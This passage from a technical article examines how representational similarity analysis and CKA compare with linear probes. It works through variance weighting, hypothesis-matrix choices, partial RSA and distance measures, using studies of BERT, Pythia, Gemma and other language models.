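The points are already centred, and the two axes are the directions of the kernel. The eigenvalues are 4 × 10² = 400 and 4 × 1² = 4. Each feature lines up perfectly with its own axis and not at all with the other, so the kernel scores are

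- A: 400 / √(400² + 4²) ≈ 1.00
- B: 4 / √(400² + 4²) ≈ 0.01

Ordinary RSA can compare the network's distance matrix with a 0/1 hypothesis matrix for each feature. Squared Euclidean distances add across axes, so the network's matrix is 400 times the matrix for A plus 4 times the matrix for B. The six pairs have distances of 4, 4, 400, 400, 404 and 404. Their Pearson correlation is about 1.00 with the matrix for A and −0.49 with the matrix for B.

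| Score | A | B | A or B after stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, in-sample fit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kernel score | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.71 |
| Pearson RSA, squared Euclidean distances | 1.00 | −0.49 | 0.50 |

The score of −0.49 comes from the design and doesn't mean that stimuli with the same value of B are unusually far apart. Each stimulus has only one partner with the same value of A, and that partner always differs in B, so the two hypothesis matrices correlate at −0.5. Any network whose distances follow A will therefore score close to −0.5 on B. With 25 stimuli for each combination of A and B, the correlation between the hypotheses shrinks to −0.01 and the score for B is almost zero. Centring the matrices as Williams describes gives a score of 0.01 for B even with four stimuli.

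Skipping the centring can also raise scores. Williams gives an example with three stimuli and two units in which CKA is zero but the cosine similarity between the uncentred distance matrices is about 1/3. No arrangement of three points in a plane gives a lower uncentred score.

The last column of the table gives the scores after multiplying the second coordinate by ten, which moves the stimuli to (±10, ±10). This adds no information, and a probe only has to divide one weight by ten to compensate. But the two features now score equally. The kernel score for A falls from 1.00 to 0.71, although no stimulus has moved along A's axis, because A now explains half of the variance instead of nearly all of it.

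Replacing the second unit with a hundred identical copies would have the same effect as the stretch. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that rescaling or duplicating features changes how much each one contributes to the linear CKA score.

### What low variance can hide

Leaving out the classifier therefore removes false positives produced by the fitting itself, but it introduces a new kind of false negative. The simplest possible probe finds feature B, yet an RSA user would conclude that the layer hardly encodes it. Comparisons between networks can miss the feature too. A second network that kept A and lost B, with its stimuli at (±10, 0), would have a CKA of 0.99995 with the first.

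Trained networks can develop this kind of imbalance even between features that they use equally. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to output two properties of a string of binary inputs, an "easy" one that was a linear function of the inputs and a "hard" one that was highly nonlinear. The network learned to output both perfectly on new inputs, each through a linear readout from its last hidden layer. In that layer, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. The kernel score is proportional to the variance a label explains, so it would be roughly ten times higher for the easy property.

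The imbalance also distorted comparisons between networks. Under RSA, a network trained on both properties closely resembled networks trained only on the easy one and differed greatly from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on the same hard property did not look particularly similar to each other. In another experiment with several properties at once, networks trained on hard properties matched each other less well than they matched networks trained on easy ones.

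Lampinen and colleagues trace this to two main causes. The first is that networks tend to give more variance to the property they learn first, usually the simpler one. Training on the harder property first narrowed the gap. The second is that a network can represent a nonlinear property in several ways. For exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, there are several ways to draw the intermediate boundaries, and they produce different distances between stimuli. A network that mixes them spreads the property thinly over many directions. How common a property is in the training data also affects its variance. None of these causes has much to do with how important the property is to the network's output.

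The experiments used artificial tasks, so the 50% and 5% figures are not estimates for a language model. But Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks, and across optimisers and forms of regularisation. Switching to cosine similarity did not remove the bias.

### Does variance matter to the rest of the network?

Variance may still be worth measuring if it affects how easily later layers can use a property. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, make this connection precise. They consider a linear decoder that tries to produce a target *z* from the representations of *M* stimuli by choosing *w* to maximise

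*z*ᵀ*Xw*/*M* − ½(*a*‖*Xw*‖²/*M* + *b*‖*w*‖²)

The first term rewards output that matches the target, *a* sets a penalty on the size of the output, and *b* sets a penalty on the size of the weights. Setting *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 gives ordinary least squares. Setting *a* = 1 with a positive *b* gives ridge regression, a standard way of regularising a probe. With *a* = 0, only the weights carry a penalty.

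Two networks can be compared by training such a decoder on each for the same target and taking the dot product of the decoders' outputs. This dot product, averaged over random targets and normalised, equals linear CKA when *a* = 0. When *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, it equals a score based on canonical correlations, which disregards variance. Linear CKA therefore measures how closely the decoders' outputs agree, on average, when large weights are penalised.

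Applied to the four stimuli above, the decoder's output is the correct label multiplied by a factor that depends on the penalties:

| Penalties | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1, *b* = 0 (least squares) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 1 (ridge) | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 10 (stronger ridge) | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| *a* = 0, *b* = 100 (weights only) | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The last row reproduces the kernel scores. Regularised probes form a continuous range between least squares and RSA, so a researcher who regularises a probe has already begun to weight by variance. This weighting doesn't show up in accuracy, because even an output of 0.01 times the label has the right sign. Harvey and colleagues motivate the penalties by noting that such a weak output would matter if the decoder were noisy. They compare large weights to strong synapses, which take a brain many resources to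 build and maintain.

A low RSA score can therefore indicate that a property is hard to read out, even if it is available in principle. However, CKA averages over all possible targets, most of which are of no interest, so a high value does not guarantee agreement on a particular target. Harvey and colleagues also derive the best and worst cases over all targets, and suggest that a fixed target may suit hypothesis-driven comparisons better.

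Kornblith and colleagues offer an empirical argument for keeping the variance. They trained ten convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then tested whether each similarity score could match a layer in one network to the same layer in another. Linear CKA succeeded 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and a score based on canonical correlations 10.6%. So the relative variance of different directions is consistent across training runs and helps identify a layer. This advantage did not carry over to transformers, where all the scores did reasonably well and canonical correlations were among the best.

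But variance can be consistent across networks without indicating how important a property is. If every network learns the easy property first, that property will account for a large share of the variance in every network, and similarity scores that weight by variance will be high. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why so many networks appear to converge on similar representations.

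One could *whiten* the representation, or rescale all its directions to have equal variance. But with *r* equal directions, the kernel score becomes the probe's *R*² divided by √*r*. It then has the same problem as the probe, because real and random labels get the same score once the directions span all possible labels. Lampinen and colleagues have a similar objection to disregarding variance. In their two-property network, all but two dimensions of the last hidden layer must be irrelevant to the output, and equal weighting would amplify those irrelevant dimensions.

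### Fitting weights before comparing

Another response is to let the data decide how much each unit should count. Kaniuth and Hebart (2022), in *Feature-reweighted representational similarity analysis*, calculate a separate similarity matrix for each unit and combine them with fitted weights:

similarity of stimuli *s* and *t* = Σ βₖ *s*ₖ*t*ₖ

Here *s*ₖ and *t*ₖ are the standardised activations of unit *k*, and βₖ is its weight. In ordinary RSA, all the weights are equal. Kaniuth and Hebart choose the weights by ridge regression so that the combined matrix predicts a target matrix, taken from brain recordings or from people's similarity judgements.

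The same idea applied to squared distances would recover feature B in the four-stimulus example by giving the first unit a weight of zero. It would not recover everything a probe can. Rotating the points by 45 degrees would make each unit carry a mixture of A and B, and no weighting of the units' separate distance matrices would then isolate B. A linear probe is unaffected by rotation because it can combine the units before any comparison.

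Fitting weights in RSA brings back the risk of overfitting that probes have. The first AlexNet layer that Kaniuth and Hebart use has 290,400 units, while their largest set of images, 118, gives 6,903 pairs. With 42 times as many weights as pairs, a regression without a strong penalty could match almost any target matrix, including a meaningless one. Kaniuth and Hebart therefore fit the weights on four fifths of the images and score the result on pairs from the remaining fifth. They set the ridge penalty by cross-validation within the training images.

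Kaniuth and Hebart hold out whole images because pairs that share an image are not independent. If the test set contains the pair *cat*–*dog* and the training set contains *cat*–*horse* and *dog*–*horse*, the regression has already been trained on both test images. Earlier work by Peterson and colleagues held out individual pairs. To check for remaining bias, Kaniuth and Hebart shuffled the labels of the target matrix 100 times in each of four analyses. The average scores were between −0.0003 and 0.0017, so the held-out procedure did not create similarity where there was none. RSA-regress, in which Chrupała and Alishahi train a regression on similarities, needs held-out stimuli for the same reason.

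Reweighting raised the match between network layers and human data in 144 of 168 comparisons, and the increase was significant in 119. It also changed which network matched best at the fifth of seven depths. Under ordinary RSA, VGG-16 was significantly better than both AlexNet and ResNet-50 in seven of eight comparisons. After reweighting, ResNet-50 was significantly better than VGG-16 in seven of eight. Researchers could therefore recommend either network depending on whether they fitted weights in their RSA.

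Any benchmark must be treated the same way as the scores compared with it. Neuroscientists often compare a model's score with a *noise ceiling*, an estimate of the best score any model could reach given the noise in the data. Kaniuth and Hebart could calculate a reweighted ceiling for 168 of their 736 comparisons, which include some where they reweighted brain recordings instead of network units. (These are not the same 168 as above, because no reweighted ceiling exists when the target is people's judgements.) Researchers often read a score above the ordinary lower estimate of the ceiling as a sign that a model explains the data fully. Of these 168 scores, 21 exceeded that estimate, but none exceeded the reweighted one.

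### Which method picks the right model?

With real data, nobody knows which network is truly the better match, so Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, simulated cases where the better match was known. They generated a response to each of 200 stimuli from a set of 20 features, then built a rival set by replacing five of the features. A method succeeded if it scored the original set higher. The feature sets correspond to two representations and the response to the label, so the regression method is a linear probe scored on its own training stimuli, with a correction for the number of features.

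The responses came from one of three rules. In the first, the response was a weighted sum of features plus noise. In the other two, Gao and colleagues calculated correlation distances between the stimuli, found the main axis of the resulting map, and used each stimulus's position on that axis, either directly or after passing it through an S-shaped curve. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 simulations in which each method chose correctly. Both RSA columns use correlation distance for the features.

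| How the response arose | Regression | RSA, Pearson | RSA, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of features | 94.2 | 91.6 | 85.3 |
| Map of distances, direct | 97.1 | 99.0 | 98.7 |
| Map of distances, S-shaped curve | 95.9 | 99.0 | 99.3 |

Regression was significantly better than Spearman RSA in the first row, and both forms of RSA were significantly better than regression in the last row. The other differences from regression were not significant, though many scores were too close to 100% to separate the methods. With 100 stimuli and the direct map, RSA with Pearson correlation reached 95.6% and regression reached 87.3%.

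RSA's advantage depended on using the distance that had generated the responses. With Euclidean distance, its accuracy on the two map-based rules fell to 85.4% and 83.4%, both below regression. These simulations favour whichever method's assumptions match the process that generated the data, a process that researchers studying a real network do not know.

Features with no effect on the response also changed accuracy. When Gao and colleagues raised the correlations among ten such features from 0.2 to 0.8, the accuracy of Pearson RSA on the first rule fell from 91.6% to 76.1%, while regression barely changed (94.2% to 93.8%). Variance weighting would explain this, because correlated features concentrate their variance in a single direction. That direction accounts for 8.2 of the 20 units of total variance at a correlation of 0.8, but only 2.8 at 0.2. Adding 40 independent irrelevant features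 instead raised RSA's accuracy to 98.5% and lowered regression's to 90.0%.

Whitening the features left regression unchanged and made RSA worse under all three rules. In one case, Euclidean RSA did little better than guessing. The algebra above shows that whitening does not have to make RSA worse. On whitened features, the kernel score is *R*²/√*r*, so it would rank two sets of equal size exactly as regression does. The loss must come from the form of RSA that Gao and colleagues used, which correlated unsquared distances without centring them.

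Gao and colleagues also tested a form of reweighting on simulated brain scans. They used ridge regression to predict each voxel from the features and scored the predictions on held-out stimuli. At low noise, reweighting raised the correct model's score from 0.367 to 0.616 and the rival's from 0.333 to 0.585, so the gap between them did not widen. At high noise, reweighting lowered the share of correct choices from 75.0% to 72.2%, or from 72.8% to 67.6% when the noise was correlated between neighbouring voxels. Only the second drop was significant.

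This seems to conflict with a simulation by Kaniuth and Hebart in which ordinary RSA preferred the wrong model and reweighting corrected the error. But their better model contained all the relevant features mixed with irrelevant ones, while their worse model lacked some of the relevant ones. Reweighting could reduce the influence of the irrelevant features in the better model but could not add the missing features to the worse one. In the simulation by Gao and colleagues, the competing model had nine of the ten relevant features and a correlated substitute for the tenth, so fitted weights helped both models about equally.

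## How much depends on the hypothesis matrix?

A hypothesis matrix, unlike a probe's labels, needs a distance for every pair of words. Linguistic theory rarely settles how large those distances should be, or whether anything besides the property under study should affect them.

### From a theory to a table of distances

A theory can even leave open which property to use. Suppose the theory is that a language model places words with related meanings close together. "Related" could describe similar things, such as *car* and *truck*, or different things that belong together, such as *car* and *road*. Papadimitriou and Prince compared the word vectors of the language model Pythia 12B with people's ratings of word pairs. The correlation was 0.56 for a set of pairs that tests similarity and 0.21 for a set that tests relatedness. For GloVe, an older method that learns one fixed vector per word,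 the correlations were 0.59 and 0.50. Pythia therefore looks about as good as GloVe if the theory is about similarity, but much worse if it is about relatedness.

The size of the entries matters less, because the usual statistics are unaffected by some changes in it. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (2021) ranks these statistics by strictness. Mean squared error requires the predicted distances to have the right size, whereas cosine similarity allows them all to be scaled by the same factor. Pearson's correlation also allows a constant to be added to every distance, so a predicted distance of zero need not mean a real zero. Rank correlations require only the right order.

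Pearson's correlation gives the same score to a 0/1 matrix for part of speech and to a matrix with entries of 1 and 2, so it does not test the 0/1 matrix's apparent prediction that all nouns have identical representations. In simulations, *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) found that correlation performed at chance when two hypotheses differed only in the ratio of their two distance levels.

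### Which noun does a verb's vector reflect?

Lepori and McCoy compare a hypothesis matrix with a *rival hypothesis*, a second matrix built in the same way for a different property, to see which fits better rather than whether a single matrix is right. Their main experiment tests whether BERT's vector for a verb reflects the verb's subject more than it reflects another noun in the sentence.

They generated sentences from two templates, one with a prepositional phrase ("The doctors by the cars are ugly") and one with a relative clause ("The … that … the … are ugly"). Any noun could fill either position, so "The cars by the doctors are ugly" also occurs. The two nouns were always both singular or both plural, so that grammatical number would not identify the subject. This left 1,863 distinct sentences with a prepositional phrase and 1,869 with a relative clause. In both templates, the non-subject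 noun is closer to the verb than the subject is, so a network that relied on nearness would favour the wrong noun.

The representation is BERT's last-layer vector for the verb, which is always *is* or *are*. For the subject hypothesis, Lepori and McCoy joined the 300-dimensional GloVe vectors of the verb and the subject, then calculated distances between the combined vectors. For the rival hypothesis, they replaced the subject with the other noun, and for a null hypothesis, with a random noun that is not in the sentence. They used Spearman's rank correlation both to measure the distances and to compare the matrices, on 100 samples of 200 sentences.

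| Noun joined to the verb | Prepositional phrase | Relative clause |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | .524 | .667 |
| Other noun in the sentence | .478 | .651 |
| Random absent noun | .440 | .600 |

All the differences within a column were significant by a sign test. The subject won in both templates, by .046 and .016.

A random noun carries almost no information about the sentence, so a score of .440 or .600 looks surprisingly high. The score probably comes from the verb's half of the vector. All three hypotheses place two sentences with *is* closer together than a sentence with *is* and one with *are*, and BERT very probably does the same. Lepori and McCoy included the verb so that it would affect every hypothesis equally.

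Another of their experiments supports this explanation. It used BERT's vector for a marker at the start of the sentence, a vector often used to summarize the whole sentence, and each hypothesis contained the GloVe vector of a single word. Because the hypotheses had no shared part, the null hypothesis scored within .034 of zero for all four sentence types. The main verb scored between .218 and .313, the highest of any word. These scores are much lower than .440 but are better evidence that the vector encodes the word.

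The null hypothesis in the verb experiment may differ from the other two in more than which noun it uses. The two nouns in the sentence always agree with the verb in number. If the random noun did not, its vector lacked a number cue that the other two hypotheses had, and part of their advantage over it could come from that cue. This problem does not affect the comparison between the subject and the other noun.

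A third experiment controlled for word order. In "The person believes that the politician loves himself", *himself* refers to the second noun, but *him* in its place would refer to the first. The correct noun scored higher in both cases (.717 against .696 for *himself*-type pronouns, .726 against .715 for *him*-type), so a preference for one position cannot explain the result.

### What does half verb and half noun assume?

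Lepori and McCoy think it very unlikely that BERT combines verb and noun in exactly equal proportions. They rely on differences between scores because each hypothesis distorts the proportions in the same way.

A simplified case shows how far this argument holds. Suppose the distances in a network are *V* + 0.5*S* + 0.3*N*, where *V*, *S* and *N* are the distances due to the verb, the subject and the other noun. Let the three be uncorrelated and equally spread. The subject hypothesis is *V* + *wS*, where the researcher picks the weight *w*. Its Pearson correlation with the network is

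(1 + 0.5*w*) / √(1.34 × (1 + *w*²))

For the other noun, 0.3 replaces 0.5, and for a random noun, 0 does.

| Weight of the noun (*w*) | Subject | Other noun | Random noun | Subject minus other noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | .966 | .889 | .773 | .077 |
| 1 | .916 | .794 | .611 | .122 |
| 2 | .773 | .618 | .386 | .155 |

The network is the same in every row. The subject hypothesis always scores highest, which supports Lepori and McCoy's reasoning, but its lead doubles between the top and bottom rows. The ranking also holds only if the rival hypotheses use the same weight. A subject hypothesis with *w* = 2 would score .773, below the .889 of a rival with *w* = 0.5.

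The rival hypotheses' distances should also be equally spread. The verb experiment ensures this by drawing both nouns from the same list. In the experiment with sentence vectors, each position had its own list of ten words, and the object scored higher than the subject (.185 against .113 in simple transitive sentences). Lepori and McCoy could not explain this difference. Perhaps the nouns on the object list differed more from one another.

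Lepori and McCoy also tried to answer their question with classifiers. They joined BERT's vector for the verb to the GloVe vector of one other word in the sentence and trained a logistic regression to decide whether that word was the subject. The classifier was right 83.2% of the time with prepositional phrases and 86.6% with relative clauses. Always answering "no" would have scored about 83% and 87%. Classifiers for the other noun and for the pronouns did no better.

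They suggest that classifiers may be unsuited to the question, but this one was bound to fail whatever BERT encodes. Logistic regression adds a score for the word to a score for the verb's vector. Within a sentence, the verb's vector is the same for every candidate word, so it cannot affect which word scores highest. The word's score doesn't help either, since any noun can be the subject. A bilinear probe like Hewitt and Liang's, which multiplies the word's vector by the verb's, could test whether the two match. So the classifier's failure is not evidence that RSA can detect something that probes cannot.

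### Grammar in a vocabulary

Papadimitriou and Prince used RSA to find out when a language model organises its vocabulary during training. They analysed 153 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B, another open model. Their representations are the input embeddings, the vectors a model stores for each word before it takes any context into account. They built five matrices for syntax:

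| Hypothesis | Distance between two words |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0 if they share one, otherwise 1 |
| Wiktionary tags | 0 if they share a tag, such as *transitive* or *informal* |
| Verb classes | 0 if VerbNet, an expert-made database, puts them in the same class |
| Part of speech and tags combined | 0 if they share both, 0.25 if only part of speech, 0.5 if only a tag |
| Random grouping | 0 if they fall in the same random group |

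In Pythia, the scores for part of speech, tags and verb classes peaked after about 15% of training and then settled at a lower level. The combined matrix had the highest score and rose more steadily. OLMo gave similar results, except that its score for part of speech kept rising.

Papadimitriou and Prince set the distances of 0.25 and 0.5 by hand, as a heuristic. Because they used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, only the order of the distances affects the score, and 0.1 and 0.4 would have given the same result. Their order treats words that share a part of speech as closer than words that share a tag. Someone who thought that *transitive* is more informative about a word than *verb* could reasonably have reversed it.

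Comparing scores across hypotheses is riskier than comparing them across stages of training, because the matrices have different maximum scores. If a matrix has few distinct values and the network's distances are all different, the tie-corrected version of τ cannot exceed

√(1 − Σ*p*²)

where each *p* is the share of pairs with a given value. A 0/1 matrix in which 20% of pairs share a category can reach at most 0.57. If only 1% of pairs share one, the limit is 0.14. A property with many small classes can therefore score lower than one with a few large classes even when both fit as well as they can. The combined matrix has more distinct values than the others, which may have contributed to its higher score.

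The random grouping avoids this problem for verb classes. It has the same number of groups as VerbNet, with the same number of words in each, so the two matrices have the same maximum. It shows how high consistent but meaningless groups can score. But it matches only the verb classes, so it is not a like-for-like baseline for part of speech or tags. Because its members are random, it also cannot show whether a real class scores well only because its words are about equally common.

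### Rank or raw count?

Papadimitriou and Prince tested frequency directly with two matrices. In the first, the distance between two words is the difference between their ranks in a frequency list, so the most common word and the third most common are 2 apart. In the second, it is the difference between their counts in a large collection of web text, which is 2.3 billion for the same two words.

These matrices differ even in which pairs are far apart. Suppose that a word's count is inversely proportional to its rank, which is roughly true of natural languages, and that the most common word occurs a million times. The table also includes a third matrix, based on the difference between the natural logarithms of the counts.

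| Pair of words, by rank | Difference in rank | Difference in count | Difference in log count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 3rd | 2 | 666,667 | 1.10 |
| 10th and 100th | 90 | 90,000 | 2.30 |
| 1,000th and 2,000th | 1,000 | 500 | 0.69 |

The count and rank matrices order the pairs in exactly opposite ways, and the logarithm matrix gives a third order, so the choice of matrix still affects the result when using a rank correlation.

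In Pythia, the score for frequency rank rose steadily throughout training, while the score for raw counts rose and fell. Papadimitriou and Prince conclude that the vocabulary reflects relative frequency more than absolute frequency. If they had used only counts, they would have had little reason to report a gradual movement towards frequency. They do not report results for log frequency, which Dirani and Pylkkänen (2023) used in a study of brain recordings, *MEG Evidence That Modality-Independent Conceptual Representations Encode Visual but Not Lexical Representations*.

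The same choice arises with numbers. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to rate the similarity of every pair of integers from 0 to 999. They then predicted the ratings from two matrices, one of the number of edits needed to turn one string of digits into the other and one of numerical distance on a logarithmic scale. Together, the two matrices explained 72.6% of the variance on average. The figure fell to 56.7% when plain differences replaced logarithmic distances.

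Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, compared several matrices for the numbers 4 to 20 to test whether models place 9 and 10 unusually far apart because 10 has an extra digit. Before collecting the data, Cacioli chose the main comparison, between a logarithmic matrix and a mixed one that adds 1.0 to the logarithmic distance when one number has one digit and the other has two. The mixed matrix scored higher at every layer in the main analysis, in all six models, by .023 to .087 on average. When Cacioli moved the boundary to 15, the logarithmic matrix scored higher.

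The bonus of 1.0 is large enough to rank every pair that crosses the boundary above every pair that does not. With natural logarithms, the largest distance between two numbers on the same side of the boundary is 0.81 (4 and 9), and the smallest distance across it, including the bonus, is 1.11 (9 and 10). Cacioli's main scores use Spearman's correlation, so any bonus above about 0.71 would have produced the same result. The comparison tests a very strong boundary and does not show whether a weaker one would fit better. A separate regression estimated the size of the bonus from the data, and the boundary explained a further 5% to 27% of the variance, depending on the model.

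### When hypotheses overlap

A matrix can also score well because it resembles the matrix for some other property. Zhao and colleagues tested two overlapping hypotheses on their language of colours and shapes. One matrix gives the number of attributes that two inputs share. The other gives 1 to two inputs with the same output label (such as "red circle") and 0 to the rest. Inputs with the same label share both attributes, so both matrices have their highest values for the same pairs. With two colours and four shapes in equal numbers, the matrices correlate at about 0.71, so a network that represented only the labels would score about 0.71 on shared attributes.

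Zhao and colleagues dealt with this by recalculating the score without the same-label pairs. The label matrix is constant over the remaining pairs, so it cannot explain differences among them. The score for shared attributes still rose early in training and fell later. This method works only when the rival hypothesis gives many pairs the same value, so it would not work for frequency.

Another approach is to check the correlations between hypotheses in advance. Dirani and Pylkkänen confirmed that all correlations between their matrices for meaning, vision, hearing and word frequency were below 0.3. This limits the problem but doesn't remove it, since a representation that matched one hypothesis perfectly would score up to 0.3 on another just because the two matrices are correlated. The main verb scored about that high in Lepori and McCoy's sentence vectors. Dirani and Pylkkänen also acknowledge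 that their measure of meaning includes features such as "has wings", which may carry visual information.

*Partial RSA* removes the overlap statistically. For a network's matrix *N*, a hypothesis *B* and a control matrix *A*, the partial correlation is

(*r*(*N*,*B*) − *r*(*N*,*A*) *r*(*A*,*B*)) / √((1 − *r*(*N*,*A*)²)(1 − *r*(*A*,*B*)²))

where each *r* is an ordinary correlation over pairs of stimuli. *Using Single-Trial Representational Similarity Analysis with EEG to track semantic similarity* (2021) applies the same method with a group of control matrices at once, repeating it at each moment of a brain recording.

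Suppose a network's distances correlate at 0.6 with word frequency and are otherwise unrelated to part of speech, but the matrices for frequency and part of speech correlate at 0.5. The part-of-speech matrix will then correlate with the network's distances at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Controlling for frequency reduces this correlation to zero.

But controlling for frequency this way only works if the control matrix codes frequency the way the network does. Suppose the researcher uses a coding that correlates at only 0.7 with the right one, and its errors are unrelated to anything else. The correlations with the control matrix then fall to 0.42 for the network and 0.35 for part of speech, and the partial correlation is 0.18, which is more than half of the original spurious score.

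Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) describe this problem in the social sciences in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. They found that controlling for an imperfectly measured variable can produce very high false positive rates, in some cases approaching 100%. The rates were highest with large samples and moderately reliable measures. RSA seems exposed to the same problem, since a few hundred stimuli produce tens of thousands of pairs, and choices such as whether to use ranks or counts make the control matrix imperfect.

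Researchers can also enter several matrices into one regression. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compares language models with brain activity this way, including matrices for rival models, an untrained model, stimulus length and experimental block. Each matrix's contribution is what it explains beyond the others.

A regression cannot determine which of two hypothesis matrices accounts for the variance that both explain. In Marjieh and colleagues' data, numerical distance alone explained about 61% of the variance and string distance alone about 21%. Together they explained 73%, so string distance added about 12 points to what numerical distance explained, and numerical distance added about 51 to what string distance explained. The remaining 10 points could belong to either.

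The added share can also be too large. Suppose a network correlates at 0.5 with hypothesis *A* and not at all with *B*, while *A* and *B* correlate at 0.5. *A* alone explains 25% of the variance, but both together explain 33%, because *B* cancels out part of *A* that is irrelevant to the network, an effect called suppression. Allowing only non-negative weights in the regression would prevent this case, since *B* needs a negative weight. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) uses such a regression but still warns that suppression probably inflated some of its estimates.

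Papadimitriou and Prince acknowledge that their design cannot separate frequency from some of the other properties they tested. For example, they found that grammatical words such as *the* reach their final arrangement earlier in training than words such as *cat*, but grammatical words are also more common. They suggest following the vectors of individual words instead of groups. Adding frequency rank as a control would help only partly, because a regression cannot attribute the variance that frequency and grammatical function share to one or the other. Lepori and McCoy largely avoided the problem by writing sentences in which any noun could fill either position, but researchers studying a whole vocabulary cannot make *the* a rare word.

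## How much depends on the distance measure?

After settling on a hypothesis matrix, a researcher still has to choose a distance measure, which compares two representations unit by unit, and a *comparison statistic*, which compares the two finished matrices pair by pair. The same measure can serve both purposes. Lepori and McCoy used Spearman's correlation for both, while Papadimitriou and Prince used it for the distances and Kendall's τ for the matrices.

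Each distance measure ignores something different:

| Distance measure | How it works | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Straight-line distance | Where the whole set of points lies relative to zero |
| Cosine | One minus the cosine of the angle | The length of each vector |
| Correlation | Cosine distance after subtracting each vector's mean over its own units | The length and mean of each vector |
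| Spearman | Correlation distance between the ranks of the units | Everything but the order of the units within each vector |
| Mahalanobis | Euclidean distance after rescaling by a covariance matrix | Differences in spread between the directions in that matrix |

The comparison statistics range from cosine, which ignores only the overall scale of the distances, to the rank correlations, which ignore everything but their order. Among the rank correlations, *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* recommends Kendall's τ-a when any hypothesis predicts ties. Ties shrink the denominator of the tie-corrected τ but not that of τ-a. For the four words in the first worked example, using τ-a lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.53, because the 0/1 matrix orders only 8 of the 15 pairs of distances.

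A researcher can also transform the distances before comparing them. Lin (2023), in *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond*, sets distances below a lower threshold to zero and those above an upper threshold to one, because pairs of stimuli that are far apart are all easy to distinguish. Each threshold is another choice the researcher has to make.

### Is *cat* closer to *dog* or to *run*?

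In an invented example, a layer has three units and represents *cat* as (1, 2, 3), *dog* as (2, 4, 6) and *run* as (3, 2, 1). The table gives the distances between these representations before and after we add a fourth unit, whose value is 20 for *cat* and *run* and 8 for *dog*.

| Distance measure | *cat*–*dog*, three units | *cat*–*run*, three units | *cat*–*dog*, four units | *cat*–*run*, four units |
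|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 3.74 | 2.83 | 12.57 | 2.83 |
| Cosine | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Correlation | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Spearman | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

With three units, Euclidean distance places *cat* closer to *run*, because the vector for *dog* is twice as long as the one for *cat*. Cosine, correlation and Spearman distance place *cat* closer to *dog*, because the vectors for those two words point in the same direction. The fourth unit's values are so large that they outweigh the other three units, which reverses the result for cosine and correlation distance. Only Spearman distance still places *cat* closer to *dog*.

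### A few units with very large values

Real language models have units like this. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each unit contributes to cosine similarity, which is a sum with one term per unit. They compared 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia in four models with 768 units per layer. In two late layers of XLNet, a single unit supplied over 99% of the average similarity.

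A large average contribution does not necessarily distort an RSA score. If a unit has nearly the same large value for every token, it pushes all the similarities towards 1, but the differences between pairs still come from the other units. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also removed the units that contributed most and checked how much of the variance in the original similarities the remaining units could explain. These are the results for the last layer of each model, with the older word2vec vectors for comparison:

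| Model | One unit removed | Three units removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82% | 23% |
| BERT | 21% | 21% |
| RoBERTa | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet | 3% | 2% |
| word2vec | 100% | 99% |

In BERT and XLNet, removing one unit of 768 largely changed which tokens counted as similar. Euclidean distance led to similar conclusions.

These units had much less influence on the models' predictions, which hardly changed when Timkey and van Schijndel set the units to zero in GPT-2 and XLNet. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. The units with the most variance responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. An RSA score based on cosine distance could therefore partly reflect punctuation and position, even if the hypothesis is about meaning.

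Some current models have the same problem. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) studied how six models represent negation in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. For each language, they averaged the difference between the representations of negated and matching affirmative sentences. They then measured the cosine similarity between the four resulting directions, before and after setting the largest unit to zero.

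| Model | All units | Largest unit set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.540 | 0.642 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.960 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.679 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.667 | 0.668 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.658 | 0.657 |

With all units included, the two larger Gemma models seem to share negation across languages far more than the others do, and the smallest Gemma model far less. Without the largest unit, all six models score between 0.64 and 0.68. In Gemma 3 4B, that unit accounted for 86% to 93% of the squared length of each direction, but it had almost nothing to do with negation. Adding or subtracting a direction while a model translates can insert or remove a "not", and zeroing the unit changed the success rate of this intervention by less than one percentage point on average in each Gemma model.

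A model's family does not predict whether it has such units in the layer under study. Nguyen and colleagues found none of comparable size in their Qwen models, but *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The largest activations in Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model were only 30 to 40. In models with very large activations in the middle layers, one or two directions accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers.

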